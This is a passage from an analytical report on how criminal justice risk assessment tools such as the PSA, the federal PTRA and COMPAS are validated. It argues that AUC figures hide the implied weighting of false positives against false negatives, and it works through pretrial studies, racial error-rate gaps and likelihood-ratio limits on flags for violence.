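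Because the AUC doesn't depend on the base rate, it is also less informative for an agency than for a researcher. In the quieter county, the police arrest only 13% of the people at the highest risk level. At a cost ratio of 3, which justifies flagging only people whose risk is above 25%, that county should flag nobody and the original county should flag half of its people, even though the AUC is 0.78 in both.

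*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) makes a similar point about preventive detention for rare violence. It estimates that at an AUC of about 0.70, roughly 70% of flags are correct if half of the people have the outcome, 25% if a tenth do and 10% if 3% do. The last two figures assume a stricter cut-off than the first. With the same cut-off as the first, they would be about 21% and 7%.

### Calibration

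To check whether a tool is calibrated, an analyst groups people by predicted risk and compares each group's average prediction with the share who had the outcome. For the invented tool, the two figures match exactly in every group.

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it cannot detect bad calibration. *Qualitätsmaße binärer Klassifikationen im Bereich kriminalprognostischer Instrumente der vierten Generation* (2018), a German paper on crime-prediction tools, gives the extreme example of a tool that could reach a perfect AUC of 1 by predicting a 10% risk for everyone who reoffends and 9% for everyone who does not. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues show that halving all of a tool's scores leaves its AUC unchanged, although high-risk people are then placed in the middle risk level if the agency keeps its old cut-offs.

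For an agency that wants to apply a cost ratio, calibration at the cut-off matters more than ranking, because the cut-off rule works only with true probabilities. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of artificial intelligence in judicial decisions, notes that very few validation studies report formal calibration measures.

Calibration also does not show how false positives are weighed against false negatives. A tool that gave all 4,000 people in the county a score of 27.5% would match the overall arrest rate exactly but would not help in deciding whom to flag.

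### A higher AUC with worse decisions

Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues use ten imaginary people to show that the tool with the higher AUC can make more mistakes. Five have the outcome, marked "+" below, and two tools rank all ten from lowest to highest score.

| | Lowest score to highest score | AUC | Accuracy at the best cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool 1 | − − − + − + − + + + | 0.88 | 80% |
| Tool 2 | − − − − + + + + − + | 0.84 | 90% |

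Pairing each person who had the outcome with each person who did not gives 25 pairs. Tool 1 orders 22 of them correctly and Tool 2 orders 21. But one cut-off for Tool 2 flags its six highest-scoring people, including all five with the outcome, so its only error is one false positive. Every cut-off for Tool 1 makes at least two errors.

In a direct reply, *On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics*, Baker, Bosch and colleagues object that accuracy has well-known faults, so its disagreement with the AUC does not prove the AUC wrong. They are right about accuracy's faults, but the example doesn't depend on that measure. At any cost ratio above 0.5, Tool 2 does less total harm than Tool 1 when each uses its best cut-off. At a ratio of 5, for instance, Tool 1's best result is two false positives and Tool 2's is one.

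Tool 1 is better only below a ratio of 0.5, where an agency considers a false positive more than twice as bad as a false negative. It is better there because it can find three of the five people without flagging anyone wrongly, while Tool 2 can find only one. Any other agency that chose Tool 1 for its higher AUC would get the worse tool.

This happens because the tools' ROC curves cross. *Forks Over Knives* (2020), a paper on criminal justice tools, warns that crossing is common when researchers compare several methods, and recommends using the AUC only when the goal is an accurate ranking. If one tool's curve is above the other's everywhere, that tool is the better choice at every cost ratio and also has the higher AUC.

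AUC is also an imprecise guide to accuracy in larger samples. Assuming that all errors are equally likely, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues calculate that an AUC of 0.65 is consistent with accuracy from 65% to 80%, depending on how common the outcome is. They add that AUCs between 0.6 and 0.75, which are typical of criminal justice tools, are especially noisy.

Baker and colleagues answer that an analyst can calculate the uncertainty of an AUC, and that other measures handle rare outcomes less well. Their claim that accuracy has no formula for a confidence interval goes too far, because accuracy is a simple proportion and statistics textbooks give several formulas for one. The main difficulty also remains, since even an exact AUC would not show how a tool performs at the cut-off an agency uses.

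### Hand's objection

David Hand's *Measuring classifier performance* (2009) raises a more basic problem with the AUC. Every cost ratio has a best cut-off, so an analyst who does not know the right ratio could calculate the smallest possible harm at each plausible ratio and average the results, giving more weight to the more plausible ratios. Hand proved that the AUC amounts to such an average, except that its weights come from the tool's own scores, not from how plausible each ratio is.

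We can show this with the invented county by treating each score in turn as the cut-off, finding the cost ratio that would justify it, and calculating the smallest total harm the county could achieve at that ratio. To make the totals comparable, we set the harm of one false positive plus one false negative to one unit. At a score of 30%, for example, a false positive counts as 0.3 units and a false negative as 0.7. The county can minimize harm by flagging only the 60% group, which produces 400 false positives and 500 false negatives, for a total harm of 400 × 0.3 + 500 × 0.7 = 470.

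| Score used as cut-off | Cost ratio | Share of people with this score | Smallest total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.67 | 25% | 440 |
| 30% | 2.3 | 25% | 470 |
| 15% | 5.7 | 25% | 335 |
| 5% | 19 | 25% | 145 |

The average is 347.5 units, or 0.087 per person. Hand's formula gives the same figure directly from the AUC:

Average harm per person = 2 × (share with the outcome) × (share without it) × (1 − AUC)

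For the county, this is 2 × 0.275 × 0.725 × (1 − 0.782) = 0.087. The AUC of 0.78 is thus an average over four equally weighted cost ratios, from 0.67 to 19.

Now suppose the county considers a cruder tool that merges the two lower groups into one with a 10% risk and the two upper groups into one with a 45% risk. Its AUC is 0.72. By the same reasoning, this is an average over cost ratios of 9 and 1.2, weighted equally. Comparing 0.78 with 0.72 therefore means judging one tool by four cost ratios and the other by two different ones. But the harm of missing a future arrest does not depend on which tool the county buys. Hand likens the comparison to measuring one person in inches and another in centimetres, then deciding who is taller from the numbers alone.

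In this case the AUC ranks the two tools correctly, because the finer one only splits the cruder one's groups and so can never do worse. Hand's problem matters in practice when ROC curves cross, which he expects to happen often because developers usually compare similar tools.

*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025), which deals with medicine, shows that the AUC is accuracy averaged over a range of base rates, and that the range depends on the model. The paper sees some merit in the AUC covering more than one base rate, but finds that the AUC cannot account for one type of error being worse than the other.

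### The H-measure and the reply to Hand

Hand proposed an alternative, the H-measure, which averages the harm over the same spread of cost ratios for every tool. It runs from 0 for a useless tool to 1 for a perfect one. Ideally, experts on the problem would choose the spread. Hand also offered a default spread, which he admitted was arbitrary, so that researchers with the same data would get the same result.

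His default is symmetrical, with half the weight on false positives being worse and half on false negatives being worse. About 69% of the weight falls on cost ratios between one third and 3, and only about 2% on ratios above 10. An agency that considers a false negative ten times as bad as a false positive would learn little from a result based on this default.

In *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012), Hand and Christoforos Anagnostopoulos revised the default for data where one outcome is much rarer than the other. Their software lets users replace the default with their own view of how serious each error is relative to the other. A validation report that used this option would have to state a weight, or at least a range of weights.

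In *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011) defended the AUC against Hand's charge of incoherence. Hand's result assumes the best cut-off for each cost ratio, which they called overly optimistic. If the cut-off is instead the score of a randomly chosen person, and every split of the total cost between false positives and false negatives is equally likely, expected harm falls in a straight line as the AUC rises. Hand's charge then no longer applies, because the distribution of cost ratios is the same for every tool. They also showed that the H-measure is a variant of an older measure, the area under the cost curve, and argued that Hand's changes to it were no better justified than the original.

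The reply is mathematically sound, and its doubt about best cut-offs fits US practice, where local teams may set their first cut-offs before they have any local data. But in this account the cut-off does not depend on the cost ratio. Even a perfect ranking has an expected loss of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, because many randomly chosen cut-offs are bad. This is a poor model for an agency that has decided how to weigh its errors and wants a tool that fits that decision.

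Flach and colleagues stress that Hand's criticism applies to the AUC as a summary of decisions, and that the AUC is sound as a measure of ranking. Both sides average over cost ratios that no court or agency chose.

Two evaluations of Minnesota's prison tool, the MnSTARR, report other measures instead of the H-measure. Grant Duwe, the research director of the state's corrections department, developed the tool. His paper, *The Development, Validity, and Reliability of the Minnesota Screening Tool*, reports AUCs between 0.73 and 0.81 and a relatively high degree of calibration. For the current version, Zach Hamilton Consulting reports the AUC, accuracy and root mean square error, which is the typical gap between a prediction and what happened. It also averages the three into a combined score, after subtracting the error from 1.

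The combined score includes accuracy, which counts false positives and false negatives equally. Accuracy also depends on a cut-off, and the report defines it without giving one. In the invented county, the combined score is 0.69 if the county flags the top two groups and 0.72 if it flags only the top one. An analyst who preferred the second cut-off for its higher score would be treating the two errors as equally serious.

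Root mean square error only partly measures calibration, although the firm treats it as a calibration measure. The invented tool is perfectly calibrated but still has an error of 0.40, because its predictions are percentages and each person is either arrested or not.

Zach Hamilton Consulting also writes that the AUC "balances the errors of false positive and false negative". A corrections official could easily take this to mean that someone has weighed the two errors against each other. The report rates an AUC of 0.71 or above as "strong" and cites a national guideline that accepts tools with an AUC above 0.64. Both thresholds apply to how well a tool ranks people, so a tool can meet them whatever cut-off it uses.

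### The case for measures without a cut-off

Many justice tools do not make yes-or-no predictions, which is a good reason not to judge them as if they did. On the PSA, for example, a score of 4 out of 6 is not a forecast that the person will be arrested. To count false positives, an analyst must first choose which scores to treat as predictions of arrest. The count then applies to that cutoff, which may not be one that any court uses.

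A scale with several levels, however, has several thresholds. Swets and colleagues note that a decision-maker with a set of graded actions might set two or three at once. On the New Orleans grid, a mistake at the threshold between Levels 4 and 5 can mean a detention hearing instead of intensive supervision, while a mistake at a lower threshold does much less harm. Each threshold therefore needs its own weighting of false positives against false negatives, and a single false positive rate for the whole tool would be misleading. Reporting the rate of arrest or missed court dates at each level avoids this problem and requires no yes-or-no prediction.

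The second defence is that the judge, not the tool, makes the decision. Baker and colleagues make a more general version of this argument, noting that many systems give probabilistic advice to human decision-makers. If a judge releases someone with a score of 6 who is never arrested again, the tool's "false positive" harmed nobody, so a tool's error count is not a count of people wrongly jailed. But a judge who relies on a score as advice needs to know what it means, and can't learn from an AUC of 0.70 whether a person with a score of 6 has a 20% or a 60% chance of missing court.

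The AUC is more useful to a developer than to a judge. A developer whose tool will be used in dozens of counties cannot know how each county weighs false positives against false negatives or how common arrests are there. The developer can reasonably show that the tool ranks people well and leave those questions to the counties. This fails if a county repeats the developer's AUC in its own validation report and nobody answers those questions.

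Baker and colleagues agree that nobody should rely on the AUC alone, and they blame careless use of statistics rather than the AUC itself. They recommend several measures together. Large, Ryan and Nielssen, in a letter about a tool for predicting violence among psychiatric patients, asked researchers to report the AUC along with "optimal" sensitivity and specificity and the accuracy of positive and negative predictions. (Specificity is 1 minus the false positive rate.)

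This would be an improvement, but the "optimal" cut-off depends on how much weight each kind of error gets. People commonly choose the cut-off where sensitivity exceeds the false positive rate by the most. Hand points out that this convention weights each error in inverse proportion to the size of its group, and considers it almost certainly inappropriate because people adopt it for convenience. In the invented county, it implies that a missed arrest is 2.6 times as bad as a false positive. In the quieter county, which has a tenth as many arrests, it implies that a missed arrest is 26 times as bad.

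Baker and colleagues say that using many measures is difficult in practice because someone choosing among tools needs a single number to rank them by. Total harm at a stated cost ratio is such a number. For people unwilling to commit to one ratio, they mention the partial AUC, which covers only a chosen part of the ROC curve. An agency that could agree only that a false negative is between two and five times as bad as a false positive would need to compare tools only at cut-offs between 17% and 33%.

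## Pretrial validation reports

A false positive before trial can put a legally innocent person in jail, so courts have a strong reason to weigh the two errors here. For pretrial validation reports, researchers follow people from release to the end of their case. They usually count missed court dates and new arrests, and often count violent arrests separately. They leave out people whom judges held for the whole period, because no one can observe what those people would have done if released (the selective labels problem).

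### The Public Safety Assessment

The newest validation of the PSA, *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025), started with 53,268 cases from six New Mexico judicial districts but kept only 10,872 felony cases from two of them, mainly because jail records elsewhere were incomplete or unreliable. In those cases, 24% of people missed a court date, 20% had a new arrest or charge, and 6% had a violent one. The AUC was 0.71 for missed court dates, 0.68 for new arrests and 0.58 for the violence flag.

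Severson and colleagues judge these figures against benchmarks common in the field, under which an AUC of 0.56 to 0.63 is poor, 0.64 to 0.70 is fair, and above 0.71 is good. They recommend that the state keep using the PSA and tell judges more about how uncertain its predictions of violence are.

They also give the outcome rate at every score, which allows a reader to rebuild the errors. For the violence flag, the counts are roughly these:

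| | Violent arrest or charge | None | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 176 | 1,212 | 1,388 |
| Not flagged | 446 | 9,038 | 9,484 |

The flag identified 28% of the people who went on to have a violent arrest or charge, and 12% of those who did not. About one flagged person in eight had a violent arrest or charge. Under the cut-off rule, detaining everyone with the flag and nobody else is the best use of the flag only if the court's cost ratio is between 6.9 and 20. Below that range, the rule favors detaining nobody, and above it, detaining everybody.

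Severson and colleagues meant to exclude people held throughout their case, but they report that only 83% of their sample was released before trial. If some of the rest were held the whole time, the true failure rates are higher than the reported ones.

*Validation of the PSA in McLean County, IL* (Greiner, Stubenberg and Halen, 2020) covers 6,345 cases in which the person spent at least one day on release. The person missed court in 18.1% of cases, and police made a new arrest in 15.5% and an arrest for a violent offense in 5.5%. The AUCs for these outcomes were 0.70, 0.67 and 0.61, respectively. The paper reports "moderate evidence" that the PSA was valid. It also reports correlations between each outcome and the score or its inputs, none above 0.35.

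Unusually, Greiner and colleagues also tested cut-offs. The PSA's two scales don't make yes-or-no predictions, so the researchers treated each possible cut-off in turn as if it separated a yes from a no. For each one, they calculated balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and the share of people without the outcome whom the tool did not flag. Balanced accuracy improved most over guessing when the cut-off was just above a score of 2 or 3.

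The McLean County report uses balanced accuracy because most people have no new arrest, so ordinary accuracy favours a tool that flags nobody. But balanced accuracy has the same built-in weight as the "optimal" cut-off that Hand criticised. McLean County had 5.5 cases without a new arrest for every case with one, so the measure treats failing to flag someone who is later arrested as 5.5 times as bad as flagging someone who is not. For missed court dates, the ratio is 4.5. A county that chose the cut-off with the highest balanced accuracy would adopt these ratios without having discussed them.

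Greiner and colleagues write that a valid tool may not match a community's values, and that validation cannot show whether a county is better off with the tool than without it, which is a question for randomised trials. They also explain how a tool that works can seem to predict badly. If it identifies the riskiest people and judges jail them, the only high scorers left in the data are the safer ones.

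This can happen even when judges have not relied on the scores. Researchers later scored everyone booked into the jail in Pierce County, Washington, in 2017 and 2018. According to the research summary on Advancing Pretrial, the APPR project's website, the courts had detained 36% of them, and people with higher scores were more likely to have been detained.

Other PSA studies rely on similar measures. In South Dakota, Policy Research (PRA) examined 4,570 cases from 2018 to 2021, and its full report, *Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County* (2025), includes AUCs and logistic regressions in its appendices. *Examining the Predictive Validity of the Public Safety Assessment* (Brittain, Georges and Martin, 2021) uses logistic regressions on 15,931 people in Volusia County, Florida. In Bernalillo County, New Mexico, a 2021 study of 10,289 felony cases found AUCs of 0.64 for missed court dates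 and new arrests and 0.57 for violence. Three years later, *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* found AUCs from 0.58 to 0.69.

One of the best-known validations is Matthew DeMichele and colleagues' 2018 study of Kentucky, but later authors report its results differently. Severson and colleagues give its AUCs as 0.67 to 0.70, while Marco Pollanen's *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* gives 0.64 to 0.66 for violence. Both ranges count as fair by the benchmarks, but neither would help a judge decide whom to hold.

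### The weight inside a release matrix

Release matrices are the local grids, like the one in New Orleans, that turn PSA scores into recommendations. *Validation of the PSA in San Francisco* (Skog and Lacoe, 2021) reports that the courts, the sheriff and the district attorney helped write that city's matrix. Severson and colleagues note that San Francisco added overrides that raise the supervision level for certain charges, and that Utah lets each county customise its matrix. Two people with the same scores can therefore receive different recommendations in different places.

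The New Mexico figures show how much a matrix can decide. The share of people with a new arrest or charge rose from 8.0% at a score of 1 to 12.2%, 20.3%, 28.1%, 34.0% and finally 40.4% at a score of 6. Suppose a county with these rates uses the score to decide who gets close supervision. It has five places to draw the line:

| Scores supervised | Supervised needlessly | Arrested without supervision | Cost ratios that justify the line |
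|---|---|---|---|
| 6 only | 460 | 1,810 | 1.5 to 1.9 |
| 5 and 6 | 1,030 | 1,510 | 1.9 to 2.6 |
| 4 to 6 | 2,430 | 970 | 2.6 to 3.9 |
| 3 to 6 | 4,150 | 530 | 3.9 to 7.2 |
| 2 to 6 | 6,630 | 180 | 7.2 to 11.5 |

The AUC is 0.68 in every row. If one county starts supervision at a score of 4 and its neighbour starts at 5, only the first supervises the 1,940 people who score 4. The two counties are acting on different views of how bad a missed arrest is, yet both could truthfully describe their tool as validated.

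A real matrix is harder to read than this because it combines the scores for new arrests and missed court dates into as many as 36 boxes, while validation reports usually give failure rates for one scale at a time. People with a 4 for new arrests might have a 1 or a 6 for missed court dates, but they are grouped together in the published rates. Even with both the matrix and the report, a reader could not work out the cost ratio for most of the matrix's lines. An agency could solve this by publishing the number of people and the failure rates in each box.

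Validators seldom examine the matrix. Greiner and colleagues describe McLean County's matrix as a product of local policy and values, and say they did not examine it. They tested the points, which are the same in every county, but not how the local matrix uses them. California's law on pretrial tools, SB 36, defines validation as measuring a tool's accuracy and reliability and any disparate effect by gender, race or ethnicity. A county can do all of that without checking whether its cutoffs are in the right place.

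### The federal tool

Federal courts use a different instrument, the Pretrial Risk Assessment (PTRA). The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts introduced it in fiscal year 2010, and according to U.S. Courts it also informs supervision strategies. Officers score 11 items, including criminal history, age, employment and substance abuse, and the total places a defendant in one of five categories.

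Cohen, Lowenkamp and Hicks, in *Revalidating the Federal Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument (PTRA)*, followed 85,369 people released between 2009 and 2015. The outcomes they measured included missed court dates (1.7%), any new arrest (6.4%), violent arrest (1.0%) and revocation of release by the court (8.1%). The AUCs ranged from 0.67 to 0.73. In 2024, Valdez Hoffer and Lowenkamp, in *Revising the Pretrial Risk Assessment (PTRA)*, repeated the analysis with 114,827 people released in cases opened between 2016 and 2022 and found AUCs from 0.68 to 0.71. All of these authors worked for the office that built the tool.

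The developers of the PTRA set the cutoffs between its categories by what Cohen and colleagues call "visual inspection and confirmation of best fit", meaning they looked for places where failure rates seemed to fall into natural groups. This is a sensible way to describe a population, but it leaves out what happens to people on either side of a cutoff.

Cohen and colleagues nevertheless came close to addressing how to weigh false positives against false negatives. They converted failure rates into odds of success, meaning no missed court date, arrest or revocation. The odds were 20 to 1 for people in the lowest risk category and 2 to 1 for those in the highest. They urged judges and officers to weigh these odds against the decision to jail someone who has not been convicted.

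By the cut-off rule, the odds of success are also the lowest cost ratio that would justify detaining the whole category. At 20 to 1, one failure would have to be at least 20 times as bad as one needless detention. The newer failure rates give the following minimum ratios:

| PTRA category | Any adverse event | Any new arrest | Violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| I (lowest) | 19 | 33 | 203 |
| II | 7.0 | 15 | 91 |
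| III | 3.6 | 8.8 | 49 |
| IV | 2.2 | 5.7 | 33 |
| V (highest) | 1.7 | 4.7 | 27 |

A judge who relied on the PTRA alone to detain people in category V for fear of violence would have to consider one violent arrest at least 27 times as bad as one needless detention. Some judges may well hold that view, and they can test it against the numbers in the reports, but no official body has said what the ratio should be.

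Whether detention looks justified depends as much on the outcome measured as on the risk category. Detaining people in category V looks far easier to justify by the first column than by the others, largely because that column includes revocations. In the 2024 study, courts revoked the release of 10.7% of people, while police arrested 8.1%. Courts can revoke release when someone breaks a condition, such as a reporting rule, so people with more conditions have more ways to fail, and some of the failures in the first column harmed nobody.

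These minimum ratios are probably too high for the people judges detain. Released defendants had an average score of 6.1 and detained defendants 8.8, and judges presumably detained the riskier defendants within each category too. Valdez Hoffer and Lowenkamp answer that the two groups' scores overlap by about 60%. Their figures imply that judges detained roughly 44% of people with a score of 7 and 60% of those with a score of 8, so people with similar scores often received opposite decisions. That makes the released group a better guide to the detained one than if judges had strictly followed the score. But they concede that the groups probably differ in ways the data do not record.

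Valdez Hoffer and Lowenkamp also tested possible successors to the PTRA. One version would replace its single score with three, for missed court dates, dangerous offences and other offences. The AUCs were 0.68, 0.74 and 0.71 respectively, but this version needed 32 factors instead of 11. A shorter version did about as well. They present the change as a gain in accuracy and a response to officers who felt that the PTRA ignored danger. Separate scores would also let a judge give different weights to a missed hearing and a violent crime.

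By contrast, *Validation of the COMPAS Risk Assessment Classification Instrument* (Blomberg, Bales and colleagues, 2010) reports that Marie VanNostrand built Virginia's early tool in 2003 from nine risk factors and tested it against a single outcome that combined missed court dates and new arrests. Of people with a score of zero, 8% failed, compared with 62% of those with a score of seven. Nobody can sensibly weigh false positives against false negatives from these rates without knowing how many of the failures were arrests.

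### Error rates by race in Broward County

The best-known argument about errors in risk assessment concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that Northpointe sold to courts and corrections agencies. Broward County, Florida, used it on people awaiting trial. Blomberg and colleagues at Florida State University validated it for the Broward Sheriff's Office in 2010. They found no earlier studies testing COMPAS on missed court dates or arrests before trial, so they compared its scores with missed court dates, any rearrest and violent rearrest, and repeated the comparisons by sex, age, race and type of offence.

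In 2016, ProPublica argued that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants, citing two error rates. Among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants were much more likely than white defendants to have a medium or high score. Among those who were rearrested, white defendants were more likely to have a low score. Northpointe replied that a given score meant about the same chance of rearrest for defendants of both races.

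In a 2016 rejoinder in the journal Federal Probation, Anthony Flores, Kristin Bechtel and Christopher Lowenkamp calculated error rates at two cut-offs instead of one. They used 5,278 Black and white defendants from ProPublica's own data, 47% of whom were rearrested within two years.

| People flagged | False positive rate, white | False positive rate, Black | Share of rearrested people not flagged, white | Share of rearrested people not flagged, Black |
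|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium and high scores | 22% | 42% | 50% | 28% |
| High scores only | 5% | 14% | 80% | 62% |

The stricter cut-off reduces false positives for both groups but does not remove the gap between them. The AUC was 0.69 for white defendants and 0.70 for Black defendants, so someone who saw only the AUCs would not know that the false positive rates were 20 percentage points apart.

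Northpointe's claim was also broadly right. Among people with high scores, 73% of white defendants and 75% of Black defendants were rearrested. The figures were 53% and 56% for medium scores, and 29% and 35% for low scores.

Both sides could be right because the two groups had different rearrest rates. Over the two years, police rearrested 39% of the white defendants and 52% of the Black defendants. Black defendants therefore had high scores more often (27%, compared with 11% of white defendants) and low scores less often (42%, compared with 67%).

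If people with the same score had been rearrested at the same rate regardless of race, using the whole sample's rates of 32% for low scores, 55% for medium and 75% for high, the actual number of people of each race at each level would have produced false positive rates of 22% for white defendants and 42% for Black defendants. The shares of rearrested people with low scores would have been 51% and 27%, respectively. These figures are almost identical to the real ones, so the gap would have appeared even if each score had meant the same thing for both races.

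A false positive rate is calculated over everyone in a group who was not rearrested, including those at low risk. A group with many low-risk members has many people who are neither flagged nor rearrested, which lowers its rate. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* credits Alexandra Chouldechova with proving in 2017 that when two groups have different base rates, a tool cannot equalise all three of positive predictive value, false positive rate and false negative rate between them. A court could equalise the false positive rates by using a different cut-off for each race, but it would then treat some people with the same risk differently.

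The gap is still harmful, even though the AUCs are equal and the scores have similar meanings for both groups. Among Broward County defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. Rearrest is also an imperfect record of crime. Flores and colleagues write that racial differences in failure rates describe the behaviour of both defendants and the criminal justice system. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, some flags count as correct in the data only because of that difference in policing.

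In their rejoinder, Flores and colleagues also criticized ProPublica's analysis for using pretrial defendants, because the makers of COMPAS had designed its recidivism scales for people on probation and parole. That is a fair complaint about the tool's use, but the county did administer those scales to pretrial defendants, so any errors affected those defendants. Flores and colleagues objected as well to reducing a three-level scale to a yes-or-no prediction, though they then did so themselves, at both possible cutoffs.

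Nobody in this exchange proposed how to weigh false positives against false negatives, but the counts in the rejoinder show the weighting each cut-off implies. Flagging medium scores as well as high ones added 651 false positives and removed 806 false negatives, so it was worthwhile only if a false negative was at least 0.8 times as bad as a false positive. Flagging low scores too would be worthwhile only if a false negative was at least 2.1 times as bad. ProPublica's cut-off, which flags medium and high scores, therefore suits someone who thinks the two errors are about equally bad, and flagging only high scores suits someone who thinks a false negative is 0.3 to 0.8 times as bad as a false positive.

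Flores and colleagues recognized that the choice of cutoff depends on values. They observed that some people might prefer the stricter cutoff because it labels fewer people high risk, while others with a low tolerance for crime would prefer the looser one, but they took the question no further. Publishing error rates is much better than publishing an AUC alone, because readers can apply their own weighting of false positives against false negatives. It does not commit the court to any weighting, however, and a court could publish the full table every year without changing its cutoff.

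### The results side by side

The table covers the five analyses that give both base rates and AUCs. Its last column grades each weight as stated, implied or none.

| Tool and source | Sample | Outcomes and base rates | AUCs, in the same order | Errors at a cut-off | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSA, New Mexico: Severson and colleagues | 10,872 cases | Missed court 24%, new arrest or charge 20%, violent 6% | 0.71, 0.68, 0.58 | Reader can rebuild them from rates at each score | Implied for the violence flag; none for the scales |
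| PTRA, federal courts: Valdez Hoffer and Lowenkamp | 114,827 people | Missed court 1.6%, arrest 8.1%, violent arrest 1.5% | 0.71, 0.68, 0.68 | Reader can rebuild them from rates in each category | None |
| PSA, McLean County: Greiner and colleagues | 6,345 cases | Missed court 18.1%, arrest 15.5%, violent arrest 5.5% | 0.70, 0.67, 0.61 | Balanced accuracy at hypothetical cut-offs | Implied for the violence flag; none for the scales |
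| PTRA, federal courts: Cohen and colleagues | 85,369 people | Missed court 1.7%, arrest 6.4%, violent arrest 1.0% | 0.67, 0.68, 0.69 | Odds of success in each category | None |
| COMPAS, Broward County: Federal Probation | 5,278 people (3,967 for violence) | Rearrest 47%, violent rearrest 17% | 0.71, 0.71 | Yes, at two cut-offs and by race | None set by a court |

No row has a stated weight, which supports Russell's claim, at least for these reports. Some researchers have begun with a cost ratio when forecasting domestic violence at arraignment, but none of the researchers here did.

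The violence flag is the exception that lets readers infer a weight, because it is a yes-or-no prediction with a known failure rate for both flagged and unflagged people. In McLean County, 13% of flagged people and 4% of the others had a violent arrest, so detaining only flagged people makes sense if missing a violent arrest is between about 7 and 24 times as bad as detaining someone who would not have had one. That is close to New Mexico's range of 7 to 20. But the PSA's developers set one threshold for every court in the country, so the same flag implies a higher ratio in a county where violent arrests are rarer. If 2% of people had a violent arrest and the flag were as informative as New Mexico's, detaining flagged people would be justified only at a ratio of 20 or more.

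The PTRA's categories have known failure rates, but they get the lowest grade because none is tied to a decision. Valdez Hoffer and Lowenkamp mention a suggestion that people in category I could be released without conditions, while the other four categories receive steadily more supervision. If a court adopted it, the line between categories I and II would imply that a false negative is between 7 and 19 times as bad as a false positive, when the outcome is any adverse event.

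### How good a flag for violence would have to be

Pollanen asks what a tool must do for its "high risk of violence" label to be right at least half the time. His answer depends on the tool's likelihood ratio, which is its sensitivity divided by its false positive rate. A likelihood ratio of 4 means that people who go on to have the outcome are four times as likely to be flagged as people who do not.

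Take 10,000 released people with a base rate of 3%, so that 300 will have a violent arrest and 9,700 will not. Suppose the tool flags 30% of the 300, or 90 people. For half of its flags to be right, it can wrongly flag no more than 90 of the 9,700, which is 0.93%. The likelihood ratio must therefore be at least 30 divided by 0.93, or about 32. The general rule follows from Bayes' theorem. If P is the required positive predictive value and b is the base rate, then:

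Likelihood ratio ≥ [P / (1 − P)] × [(1 − b) / b]

Sensitivity cancels out, so the requirement is 32 whether the tool catches 30% of future violence or 90%. It falls to 19 at a base rate of 5% and rises to 49 at 2%. Pollanen notes that base rates in New York City are often below 2%.

He estimates that current tools have likelihood ratios of 2 to 6. His main direct evidence is the Broward County data, in which COMPAS flagged 39.6% of people who had a violent rearrest and 9.2% of those who did not, a ratio of 4.3. He also cites a review that found a median AUC of 0.68 for predicting violence, and a rule of thumb that an AUC of about 0.70 corresponds to likelihood ratios below 5.

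The tools in the pretrial reports have likelihood ratios near the bottom of Pollanen's range. By the counts above, the PSA's violence flag has a ratio of about 2.4 in New Mexico and 2.6 in McLean County. The PTRA's highest category has a ratio of about 2.4 for violent arrest. New Mexico's base rate of nearly 6% is above the 2% to 5% that Pollanen considers typical, but even there a flag would need a ratio of about 16 to be right about half the people it flags.

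Recalibrating the scores does not change the likelihood ratio if people stay in the same order. A developer can adjust a scale until its probabilities match the observed rates, but the same people will be above the corresponding cutoff. A stricter cutoff may raise the ratio, but it would miss most of the people who will commit violence.

The mathematics is secure, but the conclusion that these tools fall short depends on several assumptions:

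- **The 50% target.** Pollanen borrows it from the civil standard of proof, "more likely than not", and presents it as an analogy, not as law.
- **The base rate.** He takes it from released people. If judges detained the most dangerous, the true rate is higher. He replies that doubling it from 3% to 6% would still require a likelihood ratio of about 16, and cites a study in which releasing more of the borderline defendants raised violent crime by only about half a percentage point.
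- **The range of 2 to 6.** The COMPAS figure comes from one county, with a broader definition of violence and a base rate of 17.3%. He assumes that the likelihood ratio would be about the same where violence is much rarer.
- **The outcome.** He counts arrests for violence, so unreported and unsolved crimes do not appear, and wrongful arrests do.

The 50% target is the assumption that most affects how errors are weighed, because it is equivalent to a cost ratio of 1, which treats a needless detention and a violent offence as equally bad. At a likelihood ratio of 4 and a base rate of 3%, about 11% of flags are correct. Pollanen expresses this as nine people detained to prevent one violent offence, assuming that detention prevents it. Eight of the nine are detained needlessly, so the policy is justified if one violent offence is at least eight times as bad as one needless detention. Someone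 who believes this can accept all of Pollanen's figures and still support detention.

Pollanen argues that a higher target may be more appropriate. The federal bail statute requires "clear and convincing evidence" that a defendant is dangerous, and federal judges surveyed in 1982 put that standard at about 75% on average. A 75% target implies a cost ratio of one third, meaning that a false positive counts three times as much as a false negative. At a 3% base rate, it needs a likelihood ratio of 97. Pollanen also cites Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson's cost-benefit analysis, which concluded that detention requires a risk well above 50%. He proposes that courts print the hit rate on each report to a judge, in words such as "correct approximately 1 in 9 times".

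Another of Pollanen's theorems concerns race and policing. If two groups commit violence equally often, but closer policing of one gives its non-violent members more recorded arrests, convictions and missed hearings, a tool that counts such records will wrongly flag more people in that group. In his constructed example, 15% of non-violent people in one group and 35% in the other have any given risk marker. The tool's flags are then correct 64% of the time in the first group and 11% in the second.

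He illustrates this with data from Broward County, where Black defendants had on average 1.8 times as many risk factors as white defendants and a false positive rate for violence 2.9 times as high. These figures are consistent with his theorem but support it only weakly, because the theorem assumes equal base rates and the groups in Broward did not have them. In Federal Probation's figures, the violent rearrest rate was 12% for white defendants and 21% for Black defendants, and a gap like that produces unequal false positive rates even without any difference in policing. Separating the two explanations would require a measure of violence that does not depend on whom the police choose to arrest.

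## Youth validation reports

Probation officers use most youth tools to decide how closely to supervise a young person. Validation reports on these tools usually count new arrests or adjudications. An adjudication is a juvenile court's finding that a young person broke the law, much like a conviction in adult court.

### The two reports Russell names

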